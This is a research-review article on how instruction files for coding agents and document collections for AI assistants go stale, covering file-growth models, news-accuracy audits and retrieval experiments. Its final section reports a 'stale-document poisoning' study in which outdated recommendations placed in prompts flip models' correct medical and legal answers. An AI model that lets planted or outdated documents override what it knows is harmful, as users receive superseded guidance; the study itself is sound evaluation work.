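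Coding agents now edit instruction files alongside people. Zarzycki found the mark of a coding agent on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched them. The true share is probably higher, because some tools leave no mark. A mark also doesn't show which words an agent wrote or whether a person checked them.

Divided ownership can also produce conflicting instructions. In Dawarich, an application that records where its users have been, the AGENTS.md file instructs agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, but the CLAUDE.md file specifies Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in one repository and found divergent guidance in 16.1%. They found no outright contradictions, and only about half of the pairs applied to the same part of the code, so some of the differences were probably intended.

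Many projects avoid the problem by keeping only one text. Of the 2,388 repositories in Zarzycki's census that had both files, only 598 gave each its own content. In most of the others, one file pointed to the other.

### Staleness that a path check misses

Paths are a small part of what instruction files contain. In Zarzycki's census, rules made up 53% of the statements in an average repository's files, descriptions 30%, and references such as commands and pointers 18%. A project can change its testing policy without moving any files, which leaves every path in its instructions correct.

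*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) covers six weeks in one private repository of notes and scripts, which three agent tools edited every day. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of 118 recorded failures, more than any other cause. However, a single day of auditing turned up 35 of the 48, so the count depends heavily on when somebody looked.

Automatic checks stopped particular kinds of staleness, but other kinds appeared. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi first added a check for files that have to change together, then one for wrong counts of skills and scripts when those appeared. The next problem was references to scripts that no longer existed. Each new problem appeared within one to nine days of the previous check. Agents edit this repository all day, so it presumably changes faster than most, and these intervals may not apply elsewhere.

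A language model can look for any kind of staleness, including kinds nobody has written a check for. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this on 47 statements known to be stale. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them on average, and at least 93% of the problems the audits reported were real. One half may be an overestimate, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47.

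## Why instructions are added and seldom removed

An audit can find an outdated line, but somebody still has to decide to delete it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists four occasions for adding a line to CLAUDE.md, such as when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. No comparable event prompts anyone to remove a line. Removal depends on a periodic review or an audit that the user has to start. Chakrabarti argues that files grow because adding a line takes little effort, whereas removing one safely requires knowing why someone added it, and that knowledge is soon lost. The histories of 1,867 repositories are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. In an experiment, lists of instructions stayed short because the reasons for them were recorded, though the requirements never changed during the experiment.

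### What a safe deletion requires

Developers who want to correct an AI's mistakes typically add a new prohibition and leave the existing rules alone, according to the survey by Cai and colleagues. Suppose an agent commits some generated files, and a developer takes a few seconds to add the line "Never commit generated files". A year later, a colleague wonders whether the project still needs the line. The agent has not repeated the mistake, but that may be because of the line or because a newer model wouldn't make the mistake anyway.

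Deleting the line to see whether it is still needed can mislead a maintainer if the file also contains the line "Commit only source files". Deleting either line alone does no harm, so both look useless, but deleting both lets the mistake return. To be certain of finding the shortest file that still works, a maintainer would have to test every combination of lines, and a file with *n* lines has 2^*n* combinations. The median file in Chakrabarti's data ended with 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations. Someone who knew what the two lines were for could see the overlap without any tests.

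The exponential figure overstates the testing needed to delete a single line safely. A maintainer could test and delete lines one at a time, which would take only 39 tests. Once the first of the two lines was gone, a test would show that the second was needed. The resulting file might not be the shortest possible.

Each test could still take many tasks. If a line prevents a mistake that would otherwise occur in one task out of 100, an agent has to complete about 300 tasks without the line to have a 95% chance of making the mistake at least once. Testing 39 lines like this would take nearly 12,000 tasks. Few teams would do that to shorten a text file, so instructions would seldom be removed even if the number of tests didn't grow exponentially.

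### How fading reasons make a file grow

Chakrabarti expresses the argument as a formula for the deletion hazard, the chance that developers delete an instruction at a given age if it has lasted that long:

h(a) = ρ(a) · s(a)

*a* is the instruction's age, counted in commits that change the file, and h(a) is the deletion hazard. ρ(a) is the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for the instruction. s(a) is the chance that the instruction is surplus, meaning the file would work as well without it. These two probabilities are multiplied because a careful maintainer deletes an instruction only when both conditions hold.

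The model assumes that reasons fade at a steady rate, ρ(a) = e^(−ba), where *b* is the rate of forgetting. Chakrabarti's estimate of *b* is 0.222, so the chance of recovering a reason halves about every three commits. The estimate of s is 7.2%. Putting these values into the formula gives the following:

| Age in commits | Reason still recoverable | Chance of deletion at that commit | Share of instructions left |
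|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 51% | 3.7% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 75% |

After about 20 commits, deletions almost stop, and the share of instructions left settles at 74.5%, written S∞ in the model. If developers add *A* instructions per commit, the file contains about A·S∞·t instructions after *t* commits.

When each commit adds six instructions, about 4.5 of them are never deleted (6 × 0.745). After 50 commits the file has about 224 permanent instructions, plus a few recent ones that developers will later delete. After 200 commits it has nearly 900 permanent ones. If developers never forgot the reasons for instructions, the hazard would stay at 7.2% and the file would level off at about 83 instructions (6 ÷ 0.072), because deletions would then match additions. Forgetting alone therefore makes the file grow without limit instead of levelling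 off, even if the project's requirements stay the same.

### The histories of 247,694 instructions

To test the model, Chakrabarti split every version of each file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next. The average number of instructions per file rose by 226% at its peak. Much of this increase came from a minority of files that grew enormously, since the median file ended only about 19% longer than it began. Among repositories with more than one version, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them.

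Just over half of the instructions had disappeared by the end of the record. Two-thirds of these were removed in wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least 75% of a file's instructions. The 74.5% figure excludes rewrites, so it describes lines that developers never delete individually but may still remove in a rewrite. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and almost a third of rewrites left the file empty. Chakrabarti attributes this to developers needing a reason to remove one line but not to remove all of them.

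The files then grew again. Chakrabarti followed 52 of them for ten commits before and ten commits after a rewrite, and found that they grew by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after. The files were much smaller after the rewrite, so the higher percentage represents fewer new lines. Developers also put back some of the instructions they had removed. Rewrites accounted for 67% of all removals and 60% of those later reversed, so there is no sign that rewrites discard useful lines more often than single deletions do.

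When rewrites are excluded, older instructions were less likely to be deleted, as the model predicts. This remained true after Chakrabarti controlled for file size.

### What the rival accounts predict

If developers delete lines because the project has moved on, older lines should be the most likely to be deleted. Chakrabarti found that they were less likely to be, and rejects staleness as the explanation. This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because most of the stale paths that Ghimire and Damian could date had gone stale within a month of being written. Developers who deleted every stale line immediately would therefore delete mostly young lines. Stale lines that nobody notices also do not raise the deletion rate.

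Some lines may also be bad from the start. Developers delete these quickly, and the sound ones remain, so the hazard would fall with age even if nobody forgot anything. In Chakrabarti's main analysis, the curve for this explanation fitted worse than a flat line, while the curve for fading reasons fitted well (an R² of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit). When the repositories were combined by a second method, the two fits were much closer, at 0.66 for fading reasons and 0.54 for bad lines. Both fitted curves imply that files never stop growing, so the prediction of growth is more secure than the explanation for it.

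A third explanation is that developers put a fixed amount of effort into a file, so each part of a longer file gets less attention. If so, doubling a file's length would not change the number of deletions. In the data, doubling the length raised deletions by about two-thirds. Deletions therefore rose, but by less than length did, so thinner attention is probably part of the explanation.

The best evidence for forgetting is that an instruction's author was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other committers were. Authors presumably remember their reasons better, but people may also hesitate to delete a colleague's rule even when they know why it is there. The histories contain only the hazard, which is the product of ρ and s, so how much of its decline comes from each is unknown.

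Most instructions in the files themselves come without a reason. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives give none. Chakrabarti counted only phrases such as "because" and "so that", and found them in 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki counted any justification for following a rule, but a maintainer needs to know what prompted the rule. Only 10.8% of the repositories in Zarzycki's census cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions.

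The wording of a line can also make a description look like a command. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a command but records how the code looked when somebody wrote it. When the code changes, the line becomes false but still reads like a decision the team made.

### An experiment with recorded reasons

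Chakrabarti then tested whether recording reasons would keep a file short. The experiment used IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and had a language model rediscover them. In each round, one model answered a task using the current list of instructions. A program checked the answer against two of the hidden requirements, and another model, the maintainer, then added or deleted instructions. The maintainer had no memory of earlier rounds and received only vague complaints, such as that the word count was off.

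In one version, the maintainer attached a comment to each instruction for later maintainers, which the model answering the task never saw. Each comment recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, the maintainer's guess about the requirement, what would disprove that guess, and the guesses already ruled out. One instruction was to use the letter "e" exactly eight times, and its comment recorded that six, seven, ten and fifteen had failed. Without the comment, the next maintainer could easily have tried seven again.

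The main run had 51 rounds and 184 sets of hidden requirements. The benchmark's own instructions averaged 2.2 per set and served as the reference for length.

| What the maintainer read | Instructions at the end | Excess length | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Recorded reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Comments that gave relevant reasons helped maintainers choose which lines to cut, and did not merely make them more willing to cut. In a shorter run, maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks cut their lists at least as much as those who read relevant comments, but their lists then met about five percentage points fewer requirements.

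These results are less informative about staleness because the hidden requirements never changed. The surplus lines were failed guesses and duplicates, so the experiment did not test whether a recorded reason helps anyone notice that a once-correct line has become false. The lists were also far shorter than the median file of 39 instructions. The extra lines did no measurable harm, since both groups met 44.0% of the requirements. With the benchmark's own instructions, the figure was 85.6%, so most of the difficulty lay in discovering the requirements.

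The form of the comment mattered a great deal. In a separate 15-round run, lists without comments ended 84.1% longer than the reference, lists with free-form notes 83.6% longer, and lists with structured comments 6.0% shorter. Chakrabarti had tried several other forms before settling on the structured one. Most developers would probably write something closer to the free-form notes, so the gain in everyday use could be much smaller.

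A small test used more realistic material, 11 real instruction files. One model reconstructed the reason for each instruction from the repository's history, and another pruned the file with or without those reasons. With the reasons, it deleted 17.1% of the instructions, and agents' answers then satisfied 44.2% of the applicable instructions that the repository's maintainers had kept. Without them, it deleted 6.0%, and the answers satisfied 37.6%. But the unpruned files scored 42.1%, so pruning with reasons was only slightly better than leaving the files alone. The test also shows that when a file omits the reasons for its instructions, a model can sometimes recover them from old commits.

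Developers who use Claude Code can already record the reasons for their instructions in HTML comments in CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, the program removes these comments before loading the file into a session, but an agent that opens the file directly can read them. The experiment used a similar arrangement. An alternative is to judge each rule by its results. Cai and colleagues mention RuleEvolve, a system that generates coding rules, tests them and prunes them according to how well agents perform. It needs no recorded reasons, but it requires running tests.

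### The same remedy in 1985

Researchers had already proposed recording reasons as a remedy when XCON was in use. In *Enhanced Maintenance and Explanation of Expert Systems Through Explicit Models of Their Development* (1985), Neches, Swartout and Moore argued that expert systems were hard to maintain because their developers had not recorded the knowledge and reasoning behind the design. They proposed that developers write down a field's facts separately from general principles for solving its problems. A program would combine the two to generate the working system and record how it derived each part. A maintainer could then trace a part back to the facts and principles behind it, change those and regenerate the system.

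Having a program generate rules from recorded reasons is a stronger remedy than adding comments. A developer can edit an instruction and forget to update its comment, but generated rules stay consistent with the recorded reasons. However, this approach adds to the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because someone has to express experts' reasons, as well as their conclusions, formally enough for a program to use.

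### How much lost reasons explain about old rule bases

XCON was hard to maintain partly because the reasons for its rules had been lost. Maintainers could have learned from a record of those reasons what each power-supply rule was for, but not that editing one could change which of the rules fired first.

XCON's growth and rewrites also resemble the cycle in instruction files, but much of that growth came from new products and functions, and DEC's staff were evidently willing to change old rules. They had long training and engineers they could ask, which developers who inherit an instruction file may lack.

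The thyroid program in Sydney is a better fit. The remark "possibly wrong see ken" identified who knew the reason for a rule but didn't give the reason, so it was useful only while Ken was available. This helps explain why the departures in Gill's survey did so much damage, because a company that lost its developers could no longer tell which rules it could safely change. The cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules are recorded reasons that a program can test, although maintainers use them more to add rules safely than to delete rules.

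Other rules failed even though people remembered the reasons for them. Doctors at the Boston hospital knew why patients on amiodarone needed thyroid tests, but the alert gradually stopped appearing because a drug code had changed.

### Why developers repair paths more readily than rules

A path in an instruction file needs no recorded reason, because anyone can check whether the file or folder exists. In the study by Ghimire and Damian, developers fixed 61% of the paths that went stale. But their program still flagged 50 of the 51 dependency rules at the end that it had flagged as broken when written. Some of these were false alarms, but the difference is large. Ghimire and Damian suggest that a wrong path makes an agent fail visibly, while developers rarely test whether the code follows a rule.

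Some rules can be checked. Of 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, 176 could be turned into a test, and some projects already have software that enforces such rules. But when a test finds a violation, the developer has to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong. That is harder than dealing with a missing path, which usually calls for a correction to the text.

When code breaks a rule, the reason for the rule often settles whether to change the code or the rule. If a team bans a library and explains that it is replacing it, the remaining uses should be removed. Without that explanation, they could mean that the team has changed its mind. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the detected violations had been removed four months later, and software architects often changed their model of the system instead of the code. Automatic audits therefore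 solve only part of the problem. Claude Code's audit checks for missing files, contradictory instructions and advice written for older models, and proposes edits. Even if it also reported every broken rule, someone would still need to know each rule's purpose to decide what to change.

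## Reports from organisations and from public assistants in use

One developer who wrote detailed specifications for coding agents spent one to two hours a week keeping them current, and outdated ones still misled the agents at least twice in ten weeks. When 22 public broadcasters tested public assistants on the news, a fifth of the answers had serious accuracy problems, and outdated information was one of the most common. It is harder to know how often company assistants repeat a policy that has been replaced, because a company may find out only if an employee notices the mistake and complains.

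### Specifications for a 108,000-line program

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a multiplayer simulation in 70 days of part-time work. Vasilopoulos trained mainly in chemistry, and Claude Code wrote all the code. The agents' documents grew to 54 files and about 26,200 lines, roughly one line for every four lines of code. One instruction file of about 660 lines loaded in every session. Another 34 files each described one part of the program, such as saving games, and agents searched them when needed. The other 19 files were instructions for specialist agents.

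More than half of the text in the specialists' files consisted of facts about the project. Vasilopoulos deliberately let these facts overlap with the specifications, because agents made more mistakes in difficult areas when this knowledge was not already loaded. But the overlap means that one change to the program can make two files stale.

When a code change affected a specification, Vasilopoulos had the agent update the specification in the same session, which took about five minutes. A biweekly review of all the documents took another 30 to 45 minutes. A person would have to read more than 500 lines a minute to cover every line in that time, so the review must have been a skim or largely the agent's work. Either way, it could easily have missed a stale sentence.

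The system still failed mainly because its documents went stale. In one case, a combat specification listed character statistics that the program had since started calculating differently. An agent relying on it connected the damage calculations to the old method. The code looked correct, and the conflict appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos found this error and the other known one in the session in which they occurred, but had to diagnose them by hand.

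Agents searched the specifications in 218 of the project's 283 sessions, so two failures would be a rate of less than 1%. That is a minimum, since it includes only the failures that Vasilopoulos noticed. The documents also prevented mistakes. Agents used the specification for saved games in 74 sessions without introducing a bug in that part of the program. In another case, a search for documentation on how the game drops items found nothing, which revealed an omission before the agent changed any code.

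The documents needed little upkeep, which is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The person who maintained them had directed all the work and was still there at the end, so the project didn't test what happens when an owner leaves. Ten weeks is also a short time for a knowledge base; by 1987, XCON's maintainers were dealing with seven years of other people's rules.

### How the drift detector works

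Vasilopoulos also wrote a drift detector, a small program that runs at the start of each session. It reads the recent commits and uses a list to match each changed source file to a part of the program. If a part's code has changed but its specification has not, the detector adds a warning to the text that the agent loads. In the combat example, it would add a warning if recent commits had changed how the program calculated statistics but not the combat specification.

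The path checks that researchers ran on public repositories would probably have missed the combat error, so the detector is a useful addition to them. It also gives maintainers the kind of notice that the Boston hospital's staff didn't have when the code for amiodarone changed.

But the detector checks only which files have changed, so a commit that just tidies the code can trigger a warning about a specification that is still correct. If a developer corrects one paragraph of a specification and overlooks another, no warning appears, because the file has changed. The detector also can't warn about code that isn't on the list or about changes outside the repository. Vasilopoulos suggests comparing the meaning of the code and the text as a next step, but gives no figures on how often the current warnings are right.

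### Four assistants and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger test of assistants that the public uses. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's material where possible, and its journalists rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising.

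They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. It had problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%. Accuracy varied much less between assistants, each of which had serious accuracy problems in 18 to 22% of its answers.

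The 20% is only a rough upper limit on the share of answers that were seriously wrong because they were outdated. It covers invented details as well as outdated information, according to the EBU's press release (2025), and it also includes misquotations.

The results for particular questions suggest that changing facts were part of the problem. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which changed as reports came in, had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the fixed number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. But the rate was highest, at 48%, for the question of whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, which calls for judgement as well as current facts.

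The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The BBC had also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison isn't exact.

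The people rating the answers worked for organisations with an interest in the result. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies at a United Nations event in July 2026. The article still cites the October 2025 figures. The organisations' interest is a reason for some caution about the ratings, but many of the outdated statements are plain errors of fact that anyone can check.

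### An outdated source or an outdated model

An assistant can give an outdated answer because it retrieved an old document or because it relied on what the model learned in training. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) lists outdated statements and outdated sources as separate faults, and its examples and those in the main report include both.

| Assistant and broadcaster | Outdated answer | What the cited source contained |
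|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CBC | NATO has 30 members and Sweden has not joined | The same information, in an article from 2023 |
| Copilot, BBC | A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | A report of the trial from 2006 |
| ChatGPT, Yle | Francis is the current Pope | The correct information, that Leo XIV had succeeded him |
| Gemini, Radio France | Trump's re-election is only a possibility | The correct information, on a White House page |

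In the NATO example, Copilot accurately reported an outdated article. Sweden joined in 2024, so the article was correct when CBC published it. In the Pope example, the cited source was current, so replacing old documents would not have prevented the error. The model most likely relied on its training data, although it may have used another page that it did not cite. Copilot made the same mistake for a Dutch broadcaster in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death, so it evidently had the newer fact but failed to apply it.

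The number of answers in each group is unknown. Yezza and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate kinds of fault, so the table's two cases of each cause do not show that the causes were equally common. For some errors, such as ChatGPT naming Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, the report does not identify the cause. Both kinds of symptom had already appeared in the BBC's first round, in which, according to the technology news site DIGIT, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the current British prime minister and Copilot used outdated articles about Scottish independence.

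The owner of a news archive also has less reason to remove old text than the owner of a knowledge base. The 2006 article is still a correct record of what was happening that year, so the BBC has no reason to withdraw it. Copilot wrongly presented it as current. A company, by contrast, can remove an old expenses policy from the collection its assistant searches. The broadcasters' study is therefore better evidence about how assistants handle dates than about how well organisations maintain documents.

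The request to use one broadcaster's material may have made outdated sources more common, because a search limited to CBC could return an old CBC article instead of a newer one from another outlet. Most people who ask about the news set no such limit, but company assistants often have a similar one because they search only internal documents.

### Questions that have no older answer

A later test found far fewer errors that were clearly due to outdated information. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. They based the questions on each day's BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots were not given answer options.

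Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. They attributed only 27 errors (1.8% of errors and 0.2% of all 12,600 answers) to confused dates or outdated information. In another 123 cases, or 1% of answers, the chatbot relied on its own reasoning or beliefs instead of what it had retrieved. This larger group is closer to the Pope example, but it also includes faulty inferences unrelated to the age of the information.

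Suzgun and colleagues think the count of 27 errors is too low, because confusion about dates can also occur when a chatbot answers from a different source. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources gave 10 to 12% for a different scope and time. The sorting models assigned 490 errors to this broader category of differing sources. Even if all of them had involved an outdated source, the total would be about 4% of answers.

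The choice of questions probably explains much of the low rate. "Who is the Pope?" has an older answer that was correct for 12 years and appears in many documents. A question about a figure in this morning's news usually has no older answer to retrieve, so a chatbot that misses the article is more likely to find nothing, or something only related. Failed searches and differing sources together accounted for 71.5% of the errors. The prompts also gave the current date, which many users would leave out. The results do not show that assistants had stopped confusing old facts with current ones by 2026.

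Two British tests used questions closer to those people ask about policies. In one, the consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT about tracing a lost pension, and it recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. The advice was outdated rather than invented, but it could have come from an old page or from the model's training.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or failed to recognise that a policy had changed. Daily questioning, unlike a single round, can show how long a chatbot takes to catch up after a rule changes.

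### What companies keep in their collections

Companies use retrieval for documents that change much as pension rules do. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners, whose systems searched material such as personnel documents, support tickets and technical documentation. Three had chosen RAG partly because its knowledge was easy to update, which was also a reason for separating rules from programs in expert systems. But most of the practitioners' systems were still prototypes, which may be replaced or abandoned before their documents go out of date.

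Six practitioners raised the quality of the underlying data without being prompted, and the researchers added it to their list of requirements. One hoped that RAG would make the company less dependent on particular employees. A document can preserve what an employee knew, but someone still has to own it after that employee leaves. None of the study's four research questions concerns who owns the documents or how often anyone reviews them. The researchers conducted only 13 interviews and recruited through their own network, so the study can identify concerns but not measure how common they are.

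*RAGSmith* (2025), a paper on combining retrieval methods, states that company documents change quickly and sometimes contradict one another. It describes favouring recent documents, such as the latest instructions for handling an incident, as a common response. The description is general and includes no data on how well this works.

Ranking documents by date can put the wrong one first. Suppose a company raises its hotel allowance from €150 to €180 and adds the new policy to its collection without removing the old one. The new policy ranks first, but if someone later adds meeting notes that mention €150, the notes will rank above it. If the company had instead announced the increase only by email, the old policy would still be the newest one in the collection. To prevent both errors, someone has to add the new policy, withdraw the old one and mark which documents have authority.

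Some platforms keep the records needed for this work. *KUPAS MASTER* stores the version, source and review status of each piece of knowledge, so a reviewer can trace a rule to the document behind it. But reviewers have a lot to check. From 1,576 files supplied by 20 practitioners, the platform produced 23,024 individual records and 13,113 items for shared use. That is about 656 shared items per practitioner, which would take each of them about 22 hours to review once at two minutes per item.

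Companies could measure how often their assistants give outdated answers by checking a random sample of answers against the policies in force when each answer was given. Most of the practitioners in Brehme and colleagues' study already relied on people to evaluate answers, so this would not require a new kind of test. It would be more reliable than counting complaints, because an employee who asks about the hotel allowance has no reason to question an answer of €150, whereas almost anyone can spot a wrong answer about the Pope.

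## Experiments on answering questions from outdated documents

An outdated document makes a language model's answers worse even when the current document is also provided. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with questions whose answers had recently changed on Wikipedia. The best model's score fell by about a quarter when an outdated passage accompanied the current one. That model did far worse with only the outdated passage than with no documents. Newer models seem to do better when both versions are present and clearly dated. But even a recent model such as GPT-5.5 often follows the outdated text when it is given nothing else.

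### How HoH built its questions

Ouyang and colleagues compared successive monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed. They used simple rules to remove spelling corrections and similar edits, then a small language model to remove most of the remaining pairs in which no fact had changed. For each of the 134,000 pairs left, a larger model wrote a question with two answers, one from each version of the sentence. After further checks, the set contained 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated answer.

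One question is "Who is the current Master of the Horse?", a ceremonial post in the British royal household. The June 2024 article named Lord de Mauley, and the July article named Lord Ashton of Hyde. HoH's search engine holds both versions.

A weaker question asks for the opponent in the last match included in the Jamaican football team's statistics, so the answer depends on when somebody last edited the Wikipedia page. Wikipedia's editors may also update a fact long after it changed.

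A correct answer scores 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. The reported score is the average multiplied by 100, so a program that always replied "Unsure" would score 0.

Three models answered 10,000 of the questions. For each one, the search engine supplied 20 documents, and a second program gave the model the five most relevant passages from them. Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7, Llama 3.1 8B 40.0 and Qwen 2.5 7B 29.9. (The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

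The five passages included the current answer for 73% of questions and the outdated answer for 55%. A model that used the current passage whenever it had one, and otherwise replied "Unsure", would therefore have scored about 73. Failed searches explain much of the gap between the best model's score of 51.7 and a perfect score, but not the 21 points between 51.7 and 73.

### One question in four conditions

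To test the models separately from the search, Ouyang and colleagues also chose the passages themselves. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. In each of the first three rows, the model received three passages. Any passages not listed in the row were on a similar topic but didn't contain an answer.

| What the model received | Correct | Unsure | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current passage | 93.0% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 88.7 |
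| Current and outdated passages | 81.1% | 4.7% | 14.1% | 67.0 |
| Outdated passage | 14.0% | 5.0% | 81.0% | −67.1 |
| No passages | 9.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% | −19.2 |

These are averages, so the odds for any one question may differ, but they show what to expect for the Master of the Horse. With the July passage, the model would almost certainly name Lord Ashton. With both passages it would probably still name him, but the risk of a wrong answer is more than three times as high as with the July passage alone. With only the June passage it would usually name Lord de Mauley, and with no passages it would most likely reply "Unsure".

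The outdated passage caused harm by leading the model to give wrong answers instead of admitting uncertainty. Nothing in the June passage suggests that someone new holds the post, so this is hardly a failure of reasoning. A person with only that page would probably give the same answer, as Copilot did when it relied on CBC's old article about NATO. The result shows the harm an outdated collection can do, but the condition with both passages is a better test of the model.

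Ouyang and colleagues report that outdated text beside current text lowers performance by at least 20%. That holds when the passages are sorted by relevance, but the size of the drop varies with their order. The next table compares scores, using three passages in each case. The GPT-4o figures come from a smaller sample of 1,000 questions.

| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage added, by relevance | Newest first | Newest last |
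|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 | 49.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 | 6.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 68.3 |

Putting the newest passage first cut the loss for Llama 3.1 70B to about 10%, but the same order reduced Qwen's score to nearly zero. Developers therefore can't fix the problem with one ordering rule for every model. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) also found the effect reported in *HoH*. In two small Qwen models, obsolete statements in agent memory could override retrieved corrections.

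### Why a search returns both versions

Most retrieval systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system then ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **A** and the passage's vector **B**:

cos θ = (**A** · **B**) / (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖)

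The two sentences about the Master of the Horse are almost identical except for the name. The question contains every other important word but not the name, which the user wants to know, so it does not favour Lord Ashton over Lord de Mauley. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the time limit is about equally similar to both versions.

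Keyword search has the same weakness. Without adjustment for document age, HoH's search engine put a current document among its first five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. A better embedding model found more of the current passages but also more of the outdated ones.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore lowered the rank of older pages, with a penalty that grew with age along a bell-shaped curve. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the first five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current document from 87% to 70%. Presumably, newer pages on other subjects took some of the current documents' places. A stricter method, MRAG, cut the share of questions with an outdated passage from 55% to 6%, but also cut the share with a current passage from 73% to 32%.

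Another approach is to record which document replaces which. *VersionRAG* (2025) builds a map of document versions and searches within the right version. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, VersionRAG answered 90% of the questions in a test on versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. *VersionRAG* also points out that version numbers don't always follow the order of release. For instance, a company may correct version 2 of a program after releasing version 3.

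### Superseded medical guidance and overturned rules

The models tested in HoH seldom knew the current answer without help. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether an outdated document can change a model's answer when the model already knows the current one. They collected 317 reversals from official sources in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. A typical medical reversal concerns beta-blockers, which doctors once prescribed routinely after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally.

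Ahmed and colleagues first asked each model the questions without any documents. They kept the questions it answered correctly and asked them again with one outdated recommendation in the prompt. The table shows how many of these questions each model no longer answered correctly.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47 of 55 | 33 of 54 | 12 of 48 | 16 of 39 |
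| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 of 64 | 26 of 75 | 7 of 42 | 21 of 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 | 12 of 46 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 15 |

GPT-5.5 gave up 89% of its correct medical answers, about as many as the much older Llama model. Its results look better in the other fields, although the samples for software and policy are very small.

These rates exaggerate what would happen in ordinary use. For the Qwen and Llama models in the table, the prompt described the outdated text as the "most current" documentation and included the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", so a model that used the outdated text was doing what the prompt asked. Ahmed and colleagues do not say whether GPT-5.5 received the same instruction. The documents were also one-line recommendations, without the surrounding detail that might reveal their age.

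Without the instruction or the false label, Llama 3.1 8B still lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 37%. Both models are small, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be in GPT-5.5.

A model that always relied on its training over any document would resist outdated guidance, but it would also reject the updates that retrieval is meant to provide. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current recommendation instead, it corrected 97 to 100% of the models' own medical errors. Those corrections matter most for recent changes. Without documents, 12 models correctly answered 88 to 100% of questions about long-settled medical reversals, but only 61 to 90% of questions about recent ones.

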